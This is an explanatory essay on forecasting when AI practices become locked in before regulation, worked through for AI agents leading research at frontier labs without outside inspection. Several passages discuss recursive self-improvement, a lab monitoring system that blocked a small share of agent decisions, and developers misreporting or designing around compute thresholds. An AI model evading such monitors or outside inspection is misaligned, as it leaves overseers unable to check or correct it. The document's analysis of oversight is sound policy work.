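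Forecasters can become overconfident when they treat related indicators as independent. If a second indicator also had a likelihood ratio of 4 and was independent of the first, the forecast would rise from 63 to 87 percent. But exemption requests and lobbying money often come from the same companies in the same campaign. Suppose that, among cases with early exemption requests, heavy lobbying appears in 95 percent of those that end in lock-in and 80 percent of those that don't. Heavy lobbying then has a ratio of only 1.2 and raises the forecast to 67 percent. A forecaster with ten indicators should group those that share a cause and count each group roughly once.

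Some indicators affect two parts of the forecast in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the chance of a rule by the deadline was 50 percent and the chance of lock-in if one came was 40 percent, or 20 percent overall. A shocking incident might raise the chance of a rule to 70 percent and, because angry voters make exemptions harder to grant, lower the chance of lock-in under it to 30 percent. The overall chance would then be 21 percent, almost unchanged, although a legislator would have a much better chance of passing a strict rule.

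### When a forecast justifies acting

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when a forecast of frost justifies protecting a crop, and it works for lock-in too. Let C be the cost of acting now, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability that the loss occurs if nobody acts. Acting costs C whatever happens, while waiting costs p × L on average. It is worth acting when

p > C / L.

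Suppose a state could now require firms to get consent before training on chats, at a cost of $20 million to firms and officials. If training without consent becomes locked in, it will cause users $50 million in harm, all of which the early rule would prevent. The state should act if the probability of lock-in is above 20/50, or 40 percent, so it should wait at 30 percent and act at 63 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on L, the harm an early rule would prevent. People tend to overestimate L because they assume the rule would work. If it would prevent only half of the harm, L is $25 million and the threshold is 80 percent. The cost of acting also has to include the chance that the early rule is bad. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and a legislature that has passed a weak rule may not return to the subject for years.

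Cheaper measures have lower thresholds. If spending $2 million to make developers publish how many users refuse training would avoid $10 million of the same harm, it is worth doing at any probability above 20 percent. A government unsure about a ban can therefore often justify requiring disclosure immediately, and the disclosures will improve the next forecast. When the possible loss is enormous, as with an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen, even a forecast of a few percent may justify an expensive precaution.

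The rule can also be used to calculate what an indicator is worth. In the $20 million example, acting at once costs $20 million, and never acting costs an average of 0.3 × 50, or $15 million. If the state instead acts only when the exemption requests appear, it will spend $20 million in 38 percent of cases and lose $50 million in the 6 percent of cases where the practice is locked in without any requests. The average cost is then 0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 50, or $10.6 million. That is $4.4 million less than never acting, so the indicator is worth up to $4.4 million to the state.

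Most of that value disappears if reversal becomes more expensive while the state waits. If the cost of acting rises from $20 million to $30 million, waiting for the indicator costs $14.4 million on average, barely less than never acting, so even an accurate indicator is worth little if it arrives late.

The calculation also depends on whose costs go into it. A developer's C includes its lost revenue, while most of L falls on other people. Two parties who agree on the probability of lock-in can therefore disagree about whether to act.

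### Rules that start at a threshold

A legislature can decide in advance that a duty begins when an indicator crosses a set value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to cases above it. The best-known threshold in AI is the EU's 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk. Deciding in advance can greatly shorten the response lag, because the legislature has already voted. It also weakens later demands for exemptions, since firms that invested after the rule passed knew what would happen if the practice spread.

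Liu suggests reviewing the warehouse if the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 percent. A review would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Either condition could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, or a faster competition review. Liu offers these numbers as illustrations and gives no evidence that they are the right ones.

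These triggers would be easy to avoid. A firm that increased robot hours by 19 percent every year would have 69 percent more after three years without setting off the first trigger. A trigger that also measured the change over three years would catch this increase.

A trigger can also go off by mistake. If Congress had set a duty to start when 15 percent of businesses used AI, the Census Bureau would have started it in November 2025 by rewording a survey question. Any law that relies on a statistic like this should specify the exact question and what happens if the agency changes it.

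Thresholds set in computing power have the opposite problem, because they can miss the models that matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the computing used to train leading models doubled about every six months over 13 years while the legal thresholds did not change. A fixed threshold will therefore come to cover ordinary models. The paper also notes that nobody independently verifies the amounts developers report. Developers can also build a very capable model that stays below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: adapting a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more computing each time the model answers. Existing thresholds don't count the computing used to produce answers.

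*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still defends computing power as the main trigger for regulation because regulators can measure it objectively and early, whereas tests of a model's abilities will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. It proposes using such tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. The European Commission can already revise its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. This helps keep the threshold up to date but doesn't stop developers from misreporting their compute or redesigning their models to avoid it.

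Firms also adjust to any threshold they can calculate exactly. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms under a vague rule and under a precise, computable one. The share of conduct close to the legal limit was 0.367 under the vague rule and 0.411 under the precise one, and the index of harm to consumers was about 15 percent higher under the precise rule (0.202 versus 0.175). Letting the regulator update the rule reduced the harm, but moving the threshold predictably did not reliably stop firms from seeking its edge. The simulated firms look for the edge by design, so these results show that the problem can arise but not how large it would be in AI.

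Banking regulators have dealt for longer with self-reported risk, where banks have an incentive to choose flattering assumptions. Under the latest Basel rules, the international standards for banks, a bank's own figure for its total risk cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard formula. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar check for AI developers, who would publish both their own risk estimate and one from a standard table. Outside auditors could then examine the difference. Requirements would mostly follow averages over recent weeks or months, which are harder to manipulate than a single reading, but a dangerous test result could tighten them at once. Mehta notes that labs might otherwise hurry to cross a threshold before the rules tighten, or hide their progress.

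Mehta also borrows from bank regulation a way to combine a published number with human judgment. Regulators watch how far lending has grown beyond its usual relation to the size of the economy. When the gap becomes large, they must consider making banks hold more capital and publicly explain what they decide, but the requirement is not automatic. This makes gaming the number less rewarding, since a firm just below the threshold cannot be sure it will avoid intervention.

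Mehta admits that AI has nothing as auditable as a bank's balance sheet, so the proposed measures would be estimates built on other estimates and might give false assurance. Giving officials discretion is a particular problem when the worry is lock-in, because a growing industry will press them not to act. A safer design would start the duty automatically and require officials to give public reasons for suspending it.

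## Combining the estimates: a worked forecast of AI agents doing AI research

A forecaster can combine an estimate of how fast a practice is becoming hard to reverse with an estimate of when a binding rule will apply by comparing the rule's date with the tipping point. The tipping point is the day when the reversal cost rises above what lawmakers will accept. A rule that applies before then will probably change the practice, while a later one will probably exempt the practice or fail to change it.

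### The race formula

The simplest version gives each event a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate for the tipping point e, for entrenchment, and the rate for the rule r. If the events are independent, the chance that one of them ends the race in any short period is proportional to e + r, and the tipping point accounts for e of that. The proportion never changes, so the chance that the tipping point comes first is

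e / (e + r).

Most people find waiting times easier to estimate than rates. If the rate is constant, it equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait. A median of 2 years to the tipping point gives a rate of 0.35 a year, and a median of 5 years to a rule gives 0.14. The chance that the tipping point comes first is then 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.14), or 71 percent.

That figure has no deadline. The chance that the tipping point comes first and does so within T years is

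e / (e + r) × (1 − exp(−(e + r) × T)),

where the second factor is the chance that the race has ended by then. Over three years that factor is 77 percent, so the result is 55 percent.

Neither number is the chance of lock-in, because a practice cannot be locked in until a rule has applied. The same two rates give four possible positions after three years:

| Position after three years | Chance |
|---|---|
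| A rule applied before the tipping point | 22% |
| The tipping point came first, and a rule has applied since | 12% |
| The tipping point has come, and there is still no rule | 43% |
| Neither has happened | 23% |

Only the second row counts as lock-in. A forecast of a 55 percent chance of lock-in within three years would therefore be too high by a factor of more than four, though most of the cases in the third row may become locked in later.

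### When wide use provokes a rule

Assuming constant, independent rates is convenient but unrealistic. Regulatory activity rose after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that wide use leads to earlier regulation, whereas Callander expects a larger industry to block rules more easily.

Splitting the time to the tipping point into two stages, each with a median of one year, shows how much this matters. In the first stage, the practice goes from small-scale to wide use, and in the second, from wide use to the tipping point. The average total time to the tipping point is the same as before. The median wait for a rule is still 5 years during the first stage and varies only in the second.

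| Median wait for a rule once use is wide | Chance that the tipping point comes first |
|---|---|
| 10 years (the industry blocks it) | 76% |
| 5 years (wide use has no effect) | 69% |
| 20 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 42% |

In the third row, for example, the practice has a 5 / (1 + 5), or 83 percent, chance of getting through the first stage without a rule, and a 1.67 / (1 + 1.67), or 63 percent, chance of getting through the second. Its chance of getting through both is the product, 52 percent. A forecaster who leaves out this feedback could easily be 20 or 30 points too high.

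Faster technology also changes the eventual chance that lock-in comes before regulation, but only if it speeds up one more than the other. Doubling both rates leaves the chance at 71 percent, while doubling only the rate for the tipping point raises it to 83 percent. The second case is the more realistic worry for AI, because faster laboratories do not make parliaments sit more often.

### Agents that build the next model

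An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing code, running an experiment and fixing what went wrong. Leading developers now use agents to build their next models. If better agents produce still better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. The practice to forecast is letting agents do much of a company's AI research while no outsider has a legal right to inspect the work.

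Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude to rate them.

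The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn gives more of the figures in an article by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working at once in August. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions, and its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. Nobody outside the company can work out an error rate from that ratio, because they don't know how many bad decisions the system let through. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

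Claude's share of Anthropic's code is higher than its share of research. Claude wrote 80 percent of the code in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). This share is so close to its maximum that it will soon give forecasters no new information, and it gives little evidence of who decides what to write. A better indicator is an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

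### Fitting a curve to two points

The share of work that agents lead cannot pass 100 percent, so a straight-line forecast will eventually fail. Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve becomes a straight line when the analyst converts each share p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

A share of 1 percent has log-odds of −4.60, and 26 percent has −1.05. The log-odds rose by 3.55 in the six months from February to August, or 0.59 a month. That is a minimum, because the February share was below 1 percent. A share of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, so the curve reaches that level 1.05 / 0.59, or about 1.8, months after August. On this fit, Claude has led most of Anthropic's AI research since October 2026.

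*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the same data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. The two results may agree even though they look eight months apart, because the logistic curve passes 99 percent around June 2027. The difference could be whether "leading" means doing half of the work or nearly all of it.

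Two points cannot show whether the curve is the right one. Each of these passes exactly through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August:

| Curve | Reaches 50% | Share in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, levelling off at 100% | October 2026 | 79% |
| Logistic, levelling off at 60% | November 2026 | 54% |
| Straight line | February 2027 | 43% |
| Logistic, levelling off at 40% | Never | 39% |

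A ceiling below 100 percent is plausible, because agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Progress may also come in jumps when a company starts using a new model, and a smooth curve fitted across one jump will predict the next too soon. Claude's ratings could drift as Claude changes. Anthropic may also choose to slow down, and it expects its figures to shift if developers agree to pace their work, as its chief executive has urged.

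### What newer data add

Anthropic has not published a newer share than August's, so the curve has not yet been tested directly. OpenAI's figures run to October, but they measure something different, which is how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours.

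In log-odds, those are gains of 0.15 and 0.18 a month, less than a third of the rate at Anthropic. If Claude's share grew at OpenAI's pace from August onward, it would reach 50 percent in February or March 2027. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so part of even this slower gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current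 speed-up. METR's study was not a controlled experiment, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's ability grows through more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the present gain in research labour at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about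 twelvefold.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with agents leading 26 percent of the work. If that work took no human time, and agents saved none elsewhere, the same people would work only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires saving nine tenths of human time across all work. Either agents save a great deal of time on work that people still lead, or their share has risen steeply since August, or tenfold is too high. The staff reports deserve the least weight, because METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and warned that people judge such gains badly.

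The more important conclusion for lock-in is that the share of work agents lead understates how much a company would lose without them. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months with the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are close to a direct measure of what a company would lose by giving up agents.

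### The rules on offer

American legislators have made two proposals aimed at the practice. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is more likely to pass because narrow AI bills have passed far more often than broad ones, but the new Democratic majorities would still have to get it past President Trump's veto.

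Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would not be binding until a country wrote it into law. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British bill, so the compact is better treated as a sign that rules may follow.

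Some pressure for rules comes from inside the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But one scientist's opinion is weaker evidence than a company's lobbying. General Motors turned against leaded petrol, and DuPont against CFCs, when they stood to gain from the change, and it is not yet clear that any AI developer would gain from strict inspection.

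Meanwhile, developers have begun to give outside organisations access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI described its agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These arrangements are voluntary, so the regulatory gap remains.

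METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such access goes. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may well be a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator, who could read it in confidence.

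Voluntary access also lets the company decide when it has reached its own limits. In a securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

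The agreements could move the forecast in either direction. They make a rule easier to implement, because developers have already worked out how to give inspectors access. They also give legislators a reason to do nothing, as Ethyl's acceptance of a recommended limit did in 1926.

### The forecast

A question that someone could score runs as follows. *On 31 December 2030, what will have become of AI research led by agents without outside inspection at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI?*

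A binding rule is any American law, regulation or order that limits the use of agents in AI research or gives an outside body the right to inspect it. It must take effect between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 and still be in force on the review date. Rules already in force when the question opens do not count, nor do contracts with evaluators. If no rule qualifies, the answer is "no rule". If one does, "removed" applies if at least two of the companies have stopped letting agents lead half or more of their research. "Continued under real conditions" applies if inspectors at two or more can see work that evaluators could not see when the question opened, or if the rule has limited what agents do there. Otherwise the answer is "continued unchanged or exempt". If agents lead less than half of the research at two of the companies when a rule takes effect, the judges void the question.

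The chance of a rule by the end of 2029 comes from three routes, and each figure is a judgment:

- **Federal statute, 12 percent.** This is three times the figure for a law on chat data, because members of Congress have made self-improving AI a priority and any bargain over state laws would probably include duties on the largest developers.
- **State law, 25 percent.** Six serious bills over three years, each with a 7 percent chance, would give 35 percent if they were independent. Similar bills fail together, and some would apply too late.
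- **Regulator's or president's order, 8 percent.** The 2023 executive order is a precedent, though a short-lived one.

The chance that all three fail is 0.88 × 0.75 × 0.92, or 61 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 percent. A 20 percent chance that Congress blocks state laws without requiring inspection itself lowers this to 35 percent. If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait is slightly under five years.

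How soon the tipping point arrives depends on what the rule requires. A ban on agents would take away most of the developers' research labour, if Cotra is even roughly right, so the tipping point for a ban may be a year away or less. Inspection would disrupt developers much less, and the practice as defined would end if inspectors had real access. But that access will get harder to win, because companies will have more money and more allies in government, and an inspector who could follow a hundred researchers will struggle to follow 30,000 agents. A median of 4 years for inspection seems reasonable, and anything from 2 to 8 is defensible.

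If the expected wait is 4 years for the tipping point and 5 years for a rule, the tipping point has a 5/9, or 56 percent, chance of coming first. That chance rises to 80 percent with the least favourable values, 2 years for the tipping point and 8 for a rule, and falls to 27 percent with 8 years for the tipping point and 3 for a rule.

By the end of 2029 the 35 percent chance of a rule divides into about 28 points in which the rule comes before the tipping point and 7 in which it comes after. Early rules can fail too. A law that merely wrote the present agreements into statute would leave inspectors seeing what evaluators already see, and would count as "continued unchanged". If one early rule in three is that weak, it adds about 10 points to the 7. The forecast is then:

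| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 65% |
| Removed | 1% |
| Continued under real conditions | 17% |
| Continued unchanged or exempt: locked in | 17% |

A fair range for the probability of lock-in by the review date is 10 to 25 percent. The low end assumes a 25 percent chance of a rule and a 40 percent chance that the rule fails if it comes. The high end assumes 45 and 55 percent.

The easiest way to update the estimate is to check Anthropic's next figure for Claude's share. A December share near 80 percent would support the fastest curve and should shorten the expected wait for the tipping point to perhaps 2 or 3 years. A share near 40 percent would suggest that agents are reaching a ceiling or that growth was never logistic, and would also raise the chance that the question ends up void. On the regulation side, a first Republican sponsor of Casar's narrower ban would matter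 more than another ten Democrats, because a bill that the president opposes needs votes from both parties.

Like other shocking incidents, a serious accident that investigators traced to research agents could raise the chance of a rule to perhaps 60 percent but leave the chance of lock-in by 2030 almost unchanged. Federal pre-emption without a duty to admit inspectors would cut the chance of a rule to about 12 percent and the chance of lock-in by 2030 to about 7 percent. Despite the lower chance of lock-in, this would be bad for anyone who wants oversight, because the tipping point would probably pass while no rule was in place.

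Congress could also subpoena METR's unredacted findings, as Mowshowitz recommends, and committees under new leadership could do so early in 2027. A subpoena would not count as a rule, because it would cover one set of documents on one occasion, but legislators who had read the findings would be better able to write a rule.

### Scoring the forecast

The forecast above would have the following Brier score (the sum of the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes), shown beside the score of a forecast that put 25 percent on every outcome.

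| What happens | This forecast | 25% on each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Continued under real conditions | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Continued unchanged or exempt | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Removed | 1.46 | 0.75 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecast beats the ignorance baseline of 0.75 only if no rule arrives. If its probabilities are right, its average score is 0.52, still well below the baseline.

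This score is preferable to a simple count of hits and misses because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes there is a 35 percent chance that a rule will come, and reports 35 percent, can expect a score of 0.455. If the same person reports 10 percent to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.58. The penalty is always twice the square of the difference between the belief and the report, whether the report is too high or too low.

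One result is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true chance is 35 percent on every question in a set, and one forecaster always answers 35 percent while another always answers 50. The first forecaster scores better by 0.045 a question on average, but luck typically moves the difference by about 0.29 on each question. The first forecaster's lead would be clearly distinguishable from luck only after around 160 independent questions, and nobody will have that many resolved questions about lock-in in AI for decades.

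A forecaster can get feedback sooner by also forecasting smaller questions on which the big one depends. Will Anthropic report that Claude led more than half of its research in December 2026? Will Casar introduce the narrower ban by 30 June 2027? Will G20 leaders adopt, by the end of 2027, a text that calls for independent checks? Each will resolve within about a year, so a forecaster who does badly on them will have reason to distrust the larger forecast well before 2030.

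### The direction of past errors

The Brier score squares each error, so it cannot show whether a forecaster tends to be too high or too low. Comparing the average forecast with what happened does show this. Todd made this comparison for 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting contests, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

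Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In an example closer to the present question, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's 1.9.

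These misses are a good reason not to dismiss the fastest curve for Claude's share just because it looks extreme, but a weaker reason to move every estimate by a fixed amount. They came from one period and largely from one cause, faster progress than expected, so they amount to far fewer independent errors than their total. Forecasters who now overcorrect could make the same mistake as the company leaders.

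Todd's review also covers capabilities and revenue but not laws, and forecasts about laws have been wrong in both directions. Colorado's AI law and the EU's high-risk duties were delayed, while state laws on companion chatbots spread faster than the failure rate of individual bills suggested.

A forecaster can therefore correct only the estimate for which there is evidence of bias. If the estimated wait for the tipping point is cut from 4 years to 3, the chance that it comes before a rule rises from 56 to 63 percent. The chance of lock-in by the end of 2030 rises by only a percentage point or two, because it still depends mostly on whether legislators act at all.
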